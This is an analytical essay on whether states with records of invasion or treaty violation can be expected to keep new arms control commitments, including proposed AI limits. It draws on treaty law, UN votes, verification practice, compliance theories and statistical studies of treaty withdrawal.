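# Whether states that violate international norms can be expected to honour new treaty commitments

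## What the question asks and how compliance is judged

Some states that sign treaties limiting weapons have invaded a neighbour or broken earlier agreements. Whether such states will keep a new commitment is an old question in arms control, and proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have revived it. One common answer is that a state's signature on an AI treaty is worthless if it has invaded its neighbour. Writers have made similar arguments about both China and Russia. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours AI limits partly because it intends to cheat on them. A commentary in The Dispatch, an American magazine, takes a milder view of Moscow. It calls for an exceedingly high bar of accountability in any new agreement, which presupposes that an agreement could still be worth having.

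The inference joins two rather different kinds of conduct. An invasion is public and has a visible victim. A limit on AI training would be a matter of what goes on inside data centres, and a violator could hope that nobody noticed. Invading has to predict cheating before the inference gets anywhere, and that is something to test. "Worthless" also runs together three questions that can have different answers:

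- Will the state violate the treaty in secret while claiming to keep it (a covert violation)?
- Will it leave or suspend the treaty publicly (an open exit)?
- Would the other parties learn of either early enough to offset or stop it (timely detection)?

Some invented numbers show why it matters to separate a state's likelihood of cheating from a treaty's ability to catch it. Suppose a state with a bad record has a 30 percent chance of cheating, under a treaty whose monitors would catch nine violations in ten soon enough to respond. The chance of successful cheating is 3 percent. If a state with a good record has a 5 percent chance of cheating under a treaty with no monitoring, the chance of successful cheating is 5 percent, so the less trustworthy state is the safer partner. This calculation is crude because it leaves out the fact that likely detection discourages cheating. It also leaves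 out open withdrawal from the treaty, which inspectors cannot prevent. Monitoring can only give warning of a breakout, meaning a rapid move from compliance to the prohibited capability.

### Treaties, breaches and exits

Most of the legal vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which largely codified rules that states already accepted as custom. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. A political pledge is a public commitment that its makers do not intend to be legally binding. In 2024, for example, the United States and China declared that humans should retain control of nuclear weapons (*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, 2026). Either government could go back on that declaration without breaking a treaty. Scholars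 often assert that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking a political pledge. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the research, Simmons (2010) finds this claim reasonable but notes that it assumes law has a special social status.

A norm violation is conduct that breaks a widely accepted international rule, whether or not it also breaks a specific treaty. In practice, norm violations and treaty violations overlap. For example, taking territory by force breaks both a widely accepted rule and the UN Charter, which is a treaty.

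A breach is any failure to do what a treaty requires. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a breach is material only if a state repudiates the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The other party to a two-party treaty may then terminate or suspend it. If there are more parties, the others can terminate it only by unanimous agreement, but a specially affected party may suspend it between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend it for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. Breaching a weapons limit would often meet that test, since one violator can endanger every state that complies.

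Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the breach must be of the treaty in question, so invading a neighbour is not in itself a material breach of a missile treaty or of a limit on AI training. Even cutting off diplomatic relations leaves treaties in force under Article 63, unless a treaty cannot work without those relations. Articles 73 and 75 leave open how war, or measures against an aggressor under the UN Charter, may affect a treaty. Lawyers therefore mostly assess commitments one at a time, which is nearly the reverse of inferring from one violation that a state will break its other commitments. This approach determines states' legal rights but does not predict how an invader will behave.

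Suspension stops performance temporarily without ending the treaty, and under Article 72 the parties must not obstruct its resumption in the meantime. Withdrawal ends a state's obligations under the treaty. A state may withdraw as the treaty's terms provide or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state is presumed under Article 56 to have no right to leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but not when the change results from its own breach of an obligation owed to another party. An invader therefore cannot cite the crisis its invasion caused, at least where the invaded state is a party to the treaty.

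Lawful withdrawal from a treaty does not breach it. The term "open exit" nevertheless covers both lawful and unlawful withdrawal, because a weapon built after proper notice is as dangerous to neighbouring states as any other.

### Who decides that a state broke a rule

When a state is accused of a violation, there is usually no judge whose ruling both sides must accept. Courts, states voting at the United Nations and rival governments each make some of the judgments.

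After launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution in the Security Council, as WSVN's *UN Assembly votes to demand that Russia stop war in Ukraine* recounts. The matter then went to the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. UN News' *General Assembly resolution demands end to Russian offensive in Ukraine* (2022) reports that on 2 March, 141 states voted in favour, five voted against (Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea, Russia and Syria) and 35 abstained. The General Assembly's resolution, *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022), deplored Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4) of the Charter and demanded a complete withdrawal. The UN could hardly have given a clearer verdict, but Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the war continued.

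The majority also shrank in later votes. In February 2025, a resolution upholding Ukraine's territorial integrity passed by 93 votes to 18 with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *At 3-Year Mark of Russian Federation's Invasion*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* records a vote a year later of 107 to 12 with 51 abstentions, including the United States and China. The totals are not strictly comparable because the texts differed (the 2026 one called for a ceasefire). Still, the votes concerned the same events of February 2022. Washington's policy had changed, and by then peace talks were under way that several governments said they did not want to disturb.

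Courts are less exposed to this, but they can rule only where states have given them jurisdiction. Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention. In the International Court of Justice's *Allegations of Genocide* (2024), the judges held by twelve votes to four that they had no jurisdiction to decide whether Russia's use of force had violated that convention, which did not make the invasion lawful. They agreed to consider only Ukraine's request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence of genocide by Ukraine. Newsday's *The UN's top court says it has jurisdiction* (2024) reports that an earlier order telling Russia to halt the invasion remained in place, though Moscow had flouted it. Courts are also slow. The finding reported in ABC News' *Myanmar is the first state found responsible for genocide* (2026) concerns a military crackdown in 2017.

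Rival governments make many of the accusations in arms control because they own the satellites and run the intelligence services. They can also gain from an accusation, since a state that wants to escape a limit has a lawful way out if it can establish a material breach by the other side. Commentators have their own stakes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Russia violated New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear arms, for years before it expired, and that Moscow's offer to keep observing the limits was meant to restrain the United States. The first claim is about conduct and the second about motive, so they need separate evidence.

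### Compliance is not effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches what a treaty requires, whatever the motive. Effectiveness is how far the treaty changes conduct from what it would have been otherwise. Suppose two states own 60 missiles each, have no plans for more, and sign a treaty capping each side at 100. Both comply for thirty years, but the treaty has not changed how many missiles either state has. Now suppose one of them had planned to build up to 1,000 missiles but stops at 120 because of the treaty. That state is in violation, even though the treaty has led it to build far fewer missiles than it planned.

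A treaty can also require too little to solve its problem. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, cite the whaling convention, whose parties kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. If a state with a bad record faithfully observes a treaty, that may only mean the treaty forbade nothing the state wanted to do.

### How states check on one another

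Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The basic tools are these:

- A declaration is a state's own account of what it holds, where, and what it is doing with it.
- National technical means are a state's own monitoring from outside the other's territory, for example with satellites and seismic sensors.
- On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a declared or suspected site.
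- Continuous monitoring uses cameras, seals or sensors that stay in place between visits.
- Inventories and tamper-evident logs, in the case of AI, would let monitors compare a state's declarations with its stock of chips and their recorded use.
- Hardware attestation would use cryptography to show how chips had done their work without disclosing the details of the training.

The AI tools come from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which considers an agreement to declare training runs above a set amount of compute (the processing work used to train or run an AI system, counted in operations). *Proving the Negative* begins with a dispute from early 1963, when Moscow was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each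 number was a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, and no seismologist had produced either one. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

People who want no treaty can use this kind of doubt to argue against one. Setting off a bomb in a large cavity muffles its seismic signal. Opponents of a full test ban could assume that this method would work as well as possible, while supporters stressed how hard it was to carry out. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that the science alone did not determine either side's preferred standard.

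Many treaties make no provision for checking compliance. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups: independent verification, self-reporting, consultation only, and no oversight. The last group was the largest, at nearly 40 percent. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They sorted the agreements by their formal arrangements, however, and a state can watch a rival by satellite even under a treaty that gives it no right to inspect.

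### Why the record is hard to read

It is hard to measure how often states keep their treaties. *The Engines of Compliance* (2012) quotes the best-known estimate, by the lawyer Louis Henkin, that probably "almost all nations" observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes replied that, as far as they knew, nobody had supplied evidence for this. They thought the cynical view, that states keep their word only when it suits them, was equally impossible to prove. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but over the same period it respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. That could be counted as two violations out of five, or as two out of the thousands of days on which Iraq could have attacked somebody.

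Undetected cheating makes compliance harder to judge. Suppose researchers examine 100 cases of a state belonging to an arms treaty and find four proven violations. The true number is about five if monitors catch 80 percent of violations, but about twenty if they catch 20 percent. Detection rates also vary between states. Closed societies can hide more violations, which lowers their recorded count, while states already under suspicion attract more scrutiny, which raises theirs. The size of these biases is unknown.

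Compliance records are also affected by self-selection, because states choose which treaties to join. Simmons warns that almost all studies of how treaties influence conduct face this problem, and calls the statistical corrections "highly imperfect". A government tends to sign treaties whose limits it expects to be able to live with, and its partners may refuse a treaty they cannot monitor. So if an invader has kept an arms treaty, the treaty probably suited the invader, and others probably believed they could check compliance. A treaty on AI is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

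No single kind of evidence avoids all of these difficulties. Formal models show what would follow if governments weighed advantages and disadvantages in a specified way, but cannot show that any real government does. Statistical studies find patterns across many states, subject to the problems just described. Survey experiments can isolate how people react when they hear that a country broke its word, but Simmons cautions that mass opinion does not translate easily into electoral pressure, and that results from surveys of elites may not apply to real decisions. Case histories can follow one government through an invasion and the treaties it signed afterwards, sometimes using archives that reveal what it hid, but there are few such cases and they are not a random sample. Inspection records show how long it took to uncover known violations, but provide no information about undetected ones.

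Technical tests show what a monitoring tool detects, and what secrets it leaks, under stated conditions. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley's article in War on the Rocks treats it as an open question whether they could do the same across a whole treaty, against a state trying to defeat it.

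## Theories of why states keep treaties, and what they predict of violators

Scholars disagree about why states keep treaties, and their explanations lead to different predictions for a state with a record of violations. A government that misread a rule may well keep a clearer one, while one that broke a rule because it benefited will consider what it would gain from the next violation. Few of these theorists were writing mainly about states that invade others, so several predictions below extend a theory further than its author did.

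### Breaches without a plan to cheat

Chayes and Chayes presume that states generally keep their treaties, for three reasons. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and negotiators often spend years fitting its terms to what each government can accept. Once it is in force, officials follow it by default, because reopening the question takes time and anyone who wants to break the rule has to win over the rest of the bureaucracy. Chayes and Chayes also think that governments feel some obligation to obey the law, much as people do.

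They trace most breaches to ambiguous wording, limits on states' capacity to comply, and social and economic change that happens faster or slower than the treaty requires. Ambiguity matters most in arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether this complied. The United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction, although it had promised not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct Soviet monitoring.

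Limited capacity is a weaker excuse for breaking an arms treaty. Chayes and Chayes themselves point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Capacity matters more when a government has to control private firms or do something difficult, such as destroying warheads. American and West German companies supplied Iraq's nuclear weapons programme even though both governments presumably wanted to stop such exports and were better equipped to do so than most.

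An invasion is hard to explain by unclear treaty wording or any of the other causes. Chayes and Chayes treat wilful violation as infrequent, so their theory is least useful for the states in question here. It does suggest that an invader will keep most of its other treaties, because the officials who carry them out have no reason to break them. It also suggests that many disputes under a new arms treaty will be about wording, or will arise because one side is testing how much the other will tolerate.

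Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty can survive a good deal of violation. American drivers exceed the speed limit on interstate highways by perhaps ten miles an hour on average, and the police mostly let them. Security treaties allow less leeway, but still some. Chayes and Chayes regard the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, as a deliberate breach of the ABM Treaty, yet the United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute. This is in tension with their claim, in the same article, that a violation of the ABM Treaty would provoke hostility across the board and endanger cooperation for a long time.

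### When cheating pays

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that it shows much. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras play no more wrong notes at concerts when they rehearse less, and who concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Treaty compliance is subject to the same self-selection because states choose what to promise.

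The board member failed to measure difficulty. The equivalent for treaties is the depth of cooperation, which is how much a treaty requires states to change what they would have done without it. Many arms treaties look shallow by this measure. The second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was roughly what both sides had planned.

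Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two states gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. If both start with tariffs of 100 percent, a treaty that cuts them by 5 percent will hold if the other side punishes a violation by raising its tariffs again for two periods. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. In their example, even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

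Arms control has the further difficulty that a violation may go unnoticed. A simple calculation brings this in. Let G be a state's gain from cheating undetected, L its loss if caught, and p the chance of timely detection. The state gets G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so cheating is worth on average:

(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating fails to pay when this is below zero, which is to say when:

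p > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain 10 by cheating (G) and lose 30 if caught (L), the probability of detection (p) has to be above 10/40, or 0.25, to deter it. If G is 100 and L is still 30, p has to be above 100/130, or about 0.77. Monitoring that is only just good enough for the first treaty, with p slightly above 0.25, would not deter cheating on the second unless L rose to about 300.

The compliance condition is crude. It assumes that timely detection wipes out the whole gain and that the government weighs gains and losses evenly. Deterrence also depends on the government's own estimate of p, which may be lower than the true figure if it thinks it is good at hiding violations. The condition covers only covert violation. If a state leaves the treaty openly, all that matters is whether it gains more by leaving than it loses from the response.

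The condition does not include past conduct, so a bad record matters only if it is evidence about the gain from cheating (G), the loss if caught (L), or how the government weighs them. An invasion can show that a government puts a high value on military advantage, and sanctions imposed afterward may leave it with less to lose. If G is 10 and L falls from 30 to 10, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

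L also depends on what other governments do once they know of a violation. An August 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. It also argues that hostile states are unlikely to limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, which implies that G is very large. If both claims are right, good satellites will do little to deter violations. Morse and Pratt argue that the political damage from an alleged violation depends partly on how well the accused government contests the charge, which would give that government some influence over L.

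Both camps cite the success of a treaty on oil pollution from tankers as support for their theory. From 1954 the treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at several times the legal limit. In 1978 the parties began requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes attribute the rise to how easily authorities could check compliance with the new rule. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now also detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. In the compliance condition, the chance of detection (p) and the resulting loss (L) rose together, so we cannot tell from this case which one raised compliance.

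States do sometimes cheat wilfully on arms treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy each built at least one cruiser about 20 percent larger than announced, which is hard to blame on unclear wording. But the treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are some evidence against Downs and colleagues' theory, because they made deep cuts without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier weapons programmes are a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That may be true, but it makes their theory harder to refute.

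This approach predicts that a state with a bad record will probably keep a shallow agreement, but will keep a deep one only if the chance of detection and the likely response are together enough to deter a violation. The same condition applies to a state with a good record.

### Reputation as collateral

*The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) describes an idea from a book by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, that a state making a legal promise stakes its reputation on keeping it. The reputation works like a house put up as collateral, which the lender accepts because the borrower will lose it by failing to repay. A good reputation is valuable because it makes a state's promises credible, and other states will offer more in return for a credible promise.

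*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006), an earlier essay, sets out how this might work. Other governments expect a state with a good reputation to comply with a treaty as long as compliance costs it no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y. If X were 50 and Y were 10, they would expect both states to keep a treaty that cost them 5 and both to break one that cost 80. They would expect the two to behave differently only if the cost fell between 10 and 50. So on this theory, even a state with a bad reputation can be expected to keep treaties that cost it little.

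A state's reputation changes only when its conduct surprises others. Iceland would gain nothing by promising not to invade Lesotho and keeping its word, because nobody expected it to invade. An invader therefore cannot repair its reputation by keeping easy treaties. It would have to comply when others expected it to cheat. A violation that everyone expected does no further damage either, so, perversely, a state with a very bad reputation has little left to protect. Guzman accepts that such a state may have to give up too much to build a good reputation.

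Guzman claims only that reputation has an effect at the margin. Other pressures can outweigh it, and this happens more often in national security than in trade. Reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard in national security, where a record of invasion causes the most concern.

Guzman and others count what a violator loses when states refuse to sign new treaties with it, but Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, thinks this leaves out the largest costs. Blandford argues that since the Second World War states have shown restraint by binding themselves to security institutions, so breaking a security commitment marks the violator as a threat. Other states may then form alliances against it, build up their own arms and end informal cooperation with it.

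This raises L for a government that has so far behaved well. The effect is less clear for one that has already invaded a neighbour. It may already have suffered much of this loss, in which case a further violation would add less. Its rivals' rearmament could also make a prohibited weapon more attractive, which would raise G. Blandford's theory explains why governments fear an invader, but their fear is not evidence that the invader would cheat on a particular treaty.

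### One reputation or several

Much of the writing on compliance has assumed that a state has a single reputation, so that one broken commitment lowers trust in all the others. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, found no detailed defence of this assumption. If a state had one underlying level of honesty, it should keep all its treaties about equally well, but states do not. The United States, for example, fell behind on its dues to the United Nations while paying its bills to NATO. Officials at each organisation knew about both payment records but judged the United States by how it treated their own organisation.

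Downs and Jones explain this by comparing a treaty's benefit to a state with the burden of complying, which changes over time. Suppose the benefit of one treaty exceeds the usual burden by 5, and the benefit of another exceeds it by 50. A political crisis that adds 10 to the burden of each will lead the state to break the first and keep the second. An observer who concluded from the breach that the state breaks its treaties in general would be wrong about the more valuable one.

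They conclude that a breach should lower trust in another agreement only if both of these hold:

- The same or similar sources of changing cost affect the two agreements.
- The violator values the other agreement the same as or less than the one it broke.

If a government raises tariffs because of a recession, its partners may learn nothing about whether it will keep a missile treaty, because recessions have little effect on how hard missile limits are to keep. When the United States backed away from landing troops in Haiti because of a small local force, Germany did not start to doubt American protection, since Washington plainly valued its alliance with Germany far more than it valued Haiti, but a small country that Washington valued about as much as Haiti had better reason to worry.

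The idea of "separate reputations" is less reassuring about an invader than the phrase may suggest. Downs and Jones think that security agreements are rather "central", because a major security crisis can affect how burdensome many other agreements are to keep. The fears or ambitions that led a government to invade could easily make an arms limit more burdensome too. The invader's partners have good reason to change their view of the arms treaty if the invader values it less than whatever it gave up by invading, but little reason if it values the treaty more. They cannot observe these values directly, and the invader would say that it valued the treaty highly in either case.

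Downs and Jones also make an exception for new states and new governments, which have not yet built up separate records, so partners have to judge them on whatever evidence there is. Separate records take longest to form in security matters, because states are rarely called on to honour their alliances. This may be why security scholars argue so much about what a single act reveals.

Governments do punish violators in areas unrelated to the violation, as when sanctions on Iraq for obstructing weapons inspections hit its trade. Downs and Jones call this a linkage penalty and distinguish it from a loss of trust. A state that has lost trust in a violator withdraws from the agreements where it would suffer most from another violation, whereas one that wants to coerce the violator withdraws where the violator would suffer most. Trade sanctions on an invader therefore add to L without showing that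 anyone expects the invader to break its trade agreements.

Guzman doubts that a state's reputations in different fields are completely separate. In his later book, as Brewster summarises it, he argues that a violation harms a state's reputation most in the field where it occurs and less in more distant fields. Brewster replies that a violation in one field can make compliance in another more likely. For example, voters might elect a Green Party that breaks trade rules to protect the environment, and that government would probably keep environmental treaties better than the last one did. She also objects that the theory is flexible enough to fit any outcome. When the United States violated trade law by raising steel tariffs in 2002, the theory could have accommodated either great damage to its reputation or almost none.

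Brewster mainly asks whose reputation is at stake. States last indefinitely, but the governments that decide whether to comply may not expect to be in power when the consequences arrive. A dictator who feels secure may care about the country's reputation decades ahead, while one who faces a revolt may not care about it even a year ahead. A violation can also be evidence of one set of leaders' views, the range of policies that voters will accept, or a constitution that gives leaders a free hand. A change of government removes the problem if the cause lay with the leaders, but the bad reputation will outlast them if the cause lay with the constitution.

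On this view, an invasion gives more reason to doubt a treaty signed by the leader who ordered it than one signed by a successor who opposed it. But arms treaties are meant to outlast governments, so an unreliable government may inherit a treaty that a reliable one signed. Uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can also open the way to arms control between rivals, according to the New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

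Theorists also disagree about whether to admit violators. Downs and colleagues suggest that a group may cooperate more deeply if it admits only states that will not need to defect often. Brewster answers that exclusion defeats the purpose of a treaty that needs wide membership, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brewster's argument seems right for most arms control, because the state that others trust least is often the one whose weapons they most want to limit.

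### From an invasion to a forecast

An example with invented numbers illustrates these disputes. In it, some governments are opportunists, which break rules whenever it suits them, and the rest are not. Observers initially think there is a 0.3 chance that a certain government is an opportunist. Over some period, an opportunist has a 0.6 chance of invading a neighbour, and any other government has a 0.1 chance. The government that observers are assessing then invades a neighbour.

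Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that it is an opportunist:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

The invasion has more than doubled the chance that the government is an opportunist. To estimate the chance that it will cheat on a new arms treaty, observers also need to know how often opportunists and other governments cheat on such treaties. If opportunists cheat 50 percent of the time and others 10 percent, the expected chance of cheating rises from 22 percent before the invasion to 39 percent after it. If the rates are 25 percent and 20 percent, it rises only from 21.5 percent to 23.6 percent. The second increase is smaller because opportunists cheat only slightly more often than others, even though observers have learned just as much about the government's character.

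The theorists mostly disagree about how closely one trait is linked to the other. Someone who believes in a single reputation expects a wide gap between the two rates of cheating. Downs and Jones would expect a narrow gap unless both of their conditions held. The same calculation can include Brewster's point about a change of leader. If the leader falls, and there is an even chance that the successor is of the same type and an even chance that observers return to their original 0.3, the probability of an opportunist drops to 0.51. With cheating rates of 50 and 10 percent, the forecast probability of cheating is then about 30 percent. Researchers have turned to statistics and surveys because theory alone cannot supply the true rates.

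The treaty's terms also affect the gap. If monitoring raises p well above G/(G + L) for both types of government, neither can expect to gain by cheating, and the two rates should fall and converge. An invader's character would then matter much less to the forecast, but it is difficult to get a government to accept monitoring that strong.

### Why states refuse the monitoring that would make them trustworthy

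Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control agreements are scarce because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. If a state gave the other side's inspectors enough access, they would detect cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other or care about its ambitions. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

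In their model, state B could build up its arms and state A wants to prevent this. In each round, A either takes some costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers B a settlement of their dispute. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted monitors. Detection ends the deal. B will comply with a deal only if:

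δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

δ is the weight B gives to the next round compared with this one. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that A can offer B as a reward. W is what B could expect from a conflict once armed, and V is what B gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the reward B risks losing, since A will see a successful build-up and may detect a failed one. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. As with G/(G + L), a greater temptation requires a higher chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest sufficient level of monitoring the "transparency requirement".

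Transparency also has an upper limit, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. The more A learns from monitoring, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Past some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and B, foreseeing this, refuses to allow that much monitoring. A deal is possible only if this limit is at least as high as the transparency requirement. To borrow the earlier numbers loosely, a treaty that needs a 0.77 chance of detection will fail if the inspected state can safely allow only 0.6. Coe and Vaynman's main model lets only one side arm, but their online appendix reports similar results when both can.

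The model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A would see any build-up as soon as it began and could respond as well as it could have without a treaty, so it would risk nothing by signing. This is the strongest theoretical case for making agreements with states that have bad records. It assumes that A will respond, and the National Institute for Public Policy doubts that Washington would.

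The inspecting side's record also matters in this model. B has to believe that A will not use what it learns to attack, which is harder to believe if A has attacked others. Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office that both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state no longer producing such weapons had good reason to behave the same way, so refusing inspections is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

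Negotiations between the world wars fit the model too. The great powers limited large warships without inspections because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. The oversized cruisers show that outside monitoring missed some cheating even at sea, though the British Admiralty thought only a large excess would matter.

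These cases show that governments worried about what inspectors might learn, but they do not establish how often this worry was decisive. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending a better way of inspecting would have prevented.

The gap between the two requirements is widest for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors then need access to more places. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so this difficulty is common. The gap is also wider in closed countries and at sites that hold other secrets. It narrows if a neutral body that both sides trust, and neither can infiltrate, does the inspecting and reports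 only whether the state is complying. Better satellites also help by making some inspections unnecessary.

Negotiators can also choose limits that are easier to check. Inspectors can watch the production of nuclear explosive material at a few large plants, whereas the work of turning it into a bomb could go on at many military bases. A cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads would matter much less. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspections at those bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack, and that Iran might have refused any deal that included them.

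## Statistical studies and surveys of what follows a broken commitment

The obvious way to learn whether an invasion predicts cheating is to compare many states that broke a major rule with similar states that did not, and count each group's later violations. Much of the relevant statistical work answers neighbouring questions instead, and it is easy to mistake one answer for another:

- How do violators themselves behave later?
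- How do other governments treat a state that has broken or left an agreement?
- What does the public expect of such a state?

A government may refuse to sign a treaty with a violator out of anger, even if it expects the violator to keep its word. Voters may also expect a violator to cheat and be wrong.

### How partners treat a state that leaves a treaty

The most extensive data are on how states respond when a treaty partner openly withdraws. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) asked whether governments become less willing to join treaties alongside a state that has left one. Schmidt used the United Nations Treaty Series, a public register of treaties, which records 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. Schmidt counted only 572 occasions on which one state left a treaty while the others stayed, and kept the 222 in which that state was the first to leave,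 because one exit tends to prompt more.

Schmidt measured each state's cooperation with the leaver by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties that state ratified in a year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so its count towards the United States for that year is four. The count depends on what the other state does, so a fall is hard to attribute to the leaver losing interest in treaties.

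Treaty-making might be slowing everywhere at the time of an exit, so a simple comparison of before and after could mislead. Schmidt therefore compared states that belonged to the abandoned treaty with states that did not. In the paper's worked example, members ratify an average of 1.5 treaties with the departing state before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5. The non-members' fall suggests that half of the members' decline would have happened anyway, which leaves 0.5 treaties as the estimated effect of the exit. With the real data, Schmidt matched each member to non-members that had similar trade, power and levels of democracy and had cooperated with the departing state about as much over the previous four years.

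After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it over the next seven years than the comparison with non-members would predict. That figure comes from a conference version of the paper, and Schmidt's summary of the published article gives 7 to 8 percent. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and 9.8 percent after four. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, the seven-year gap means 339 ratifications instead of 368, so more than nine-tenths of the expected cooperation still went ahead.

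Non-members' behaviour did not change detectably. Schmidt takes this as evidence against the usual theory of reputation. Withdrawal is public, so if it showed that a state's commitments were unreliable, non-members should have pulled back as well. Schmidt argues that states learn from direct experience, and the members went through the quarrel, had to defend the treaty in public and suffered the consequences of the exit.

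The argument is good, but those who believe reputation matters have a reply. Downs and Jones would expect a broken commitment to worry mainly states whose own agreements with the leaver face similar pressures, and members of the abandoned treaty may have more such agreements. Schmidt's matching accounts for how much two states cooperate but not for how much each had at stake in the treaty, which Schmidt acknowledges could bias the result. Relations may also have been worsening already, with the exit only a symptom, but members' ratifications did not fall in the years just before the exit.

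### How far the damage spreads

How far the damage from leaving a treaty spreads bears on whether a state has one reputation or several. Schmidt put economic and security treaties in one group, because an exit directly hurts the remaining members, and environmental and human rights treaties in another, because the harm is more diffuse. After an exit from a treaty in either group, the remaining members ratified fewer treaties in that group with the state that had left. Only exits from economic and security treaties had a substantial effect on treaties in the other group.

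The combined finding for economic and security treaties mostly reflects economic agreements, because 121 of the 222 exits were from economic treaties and only nine were from security treaties. Some treaties belonged to both groups, and when Schmidt removed these, the effect across groups became weaker.

The reaction was stronger when a great power left, when the treaty had at least twenty members, and when the state was leaving the charter of an international organisation. It was about the same whether or not the state's government had changed since the exit. This fits poorly with Brewster's suggestion that a new leader should get a fresh hearing, at least if the previous leader was the problem.

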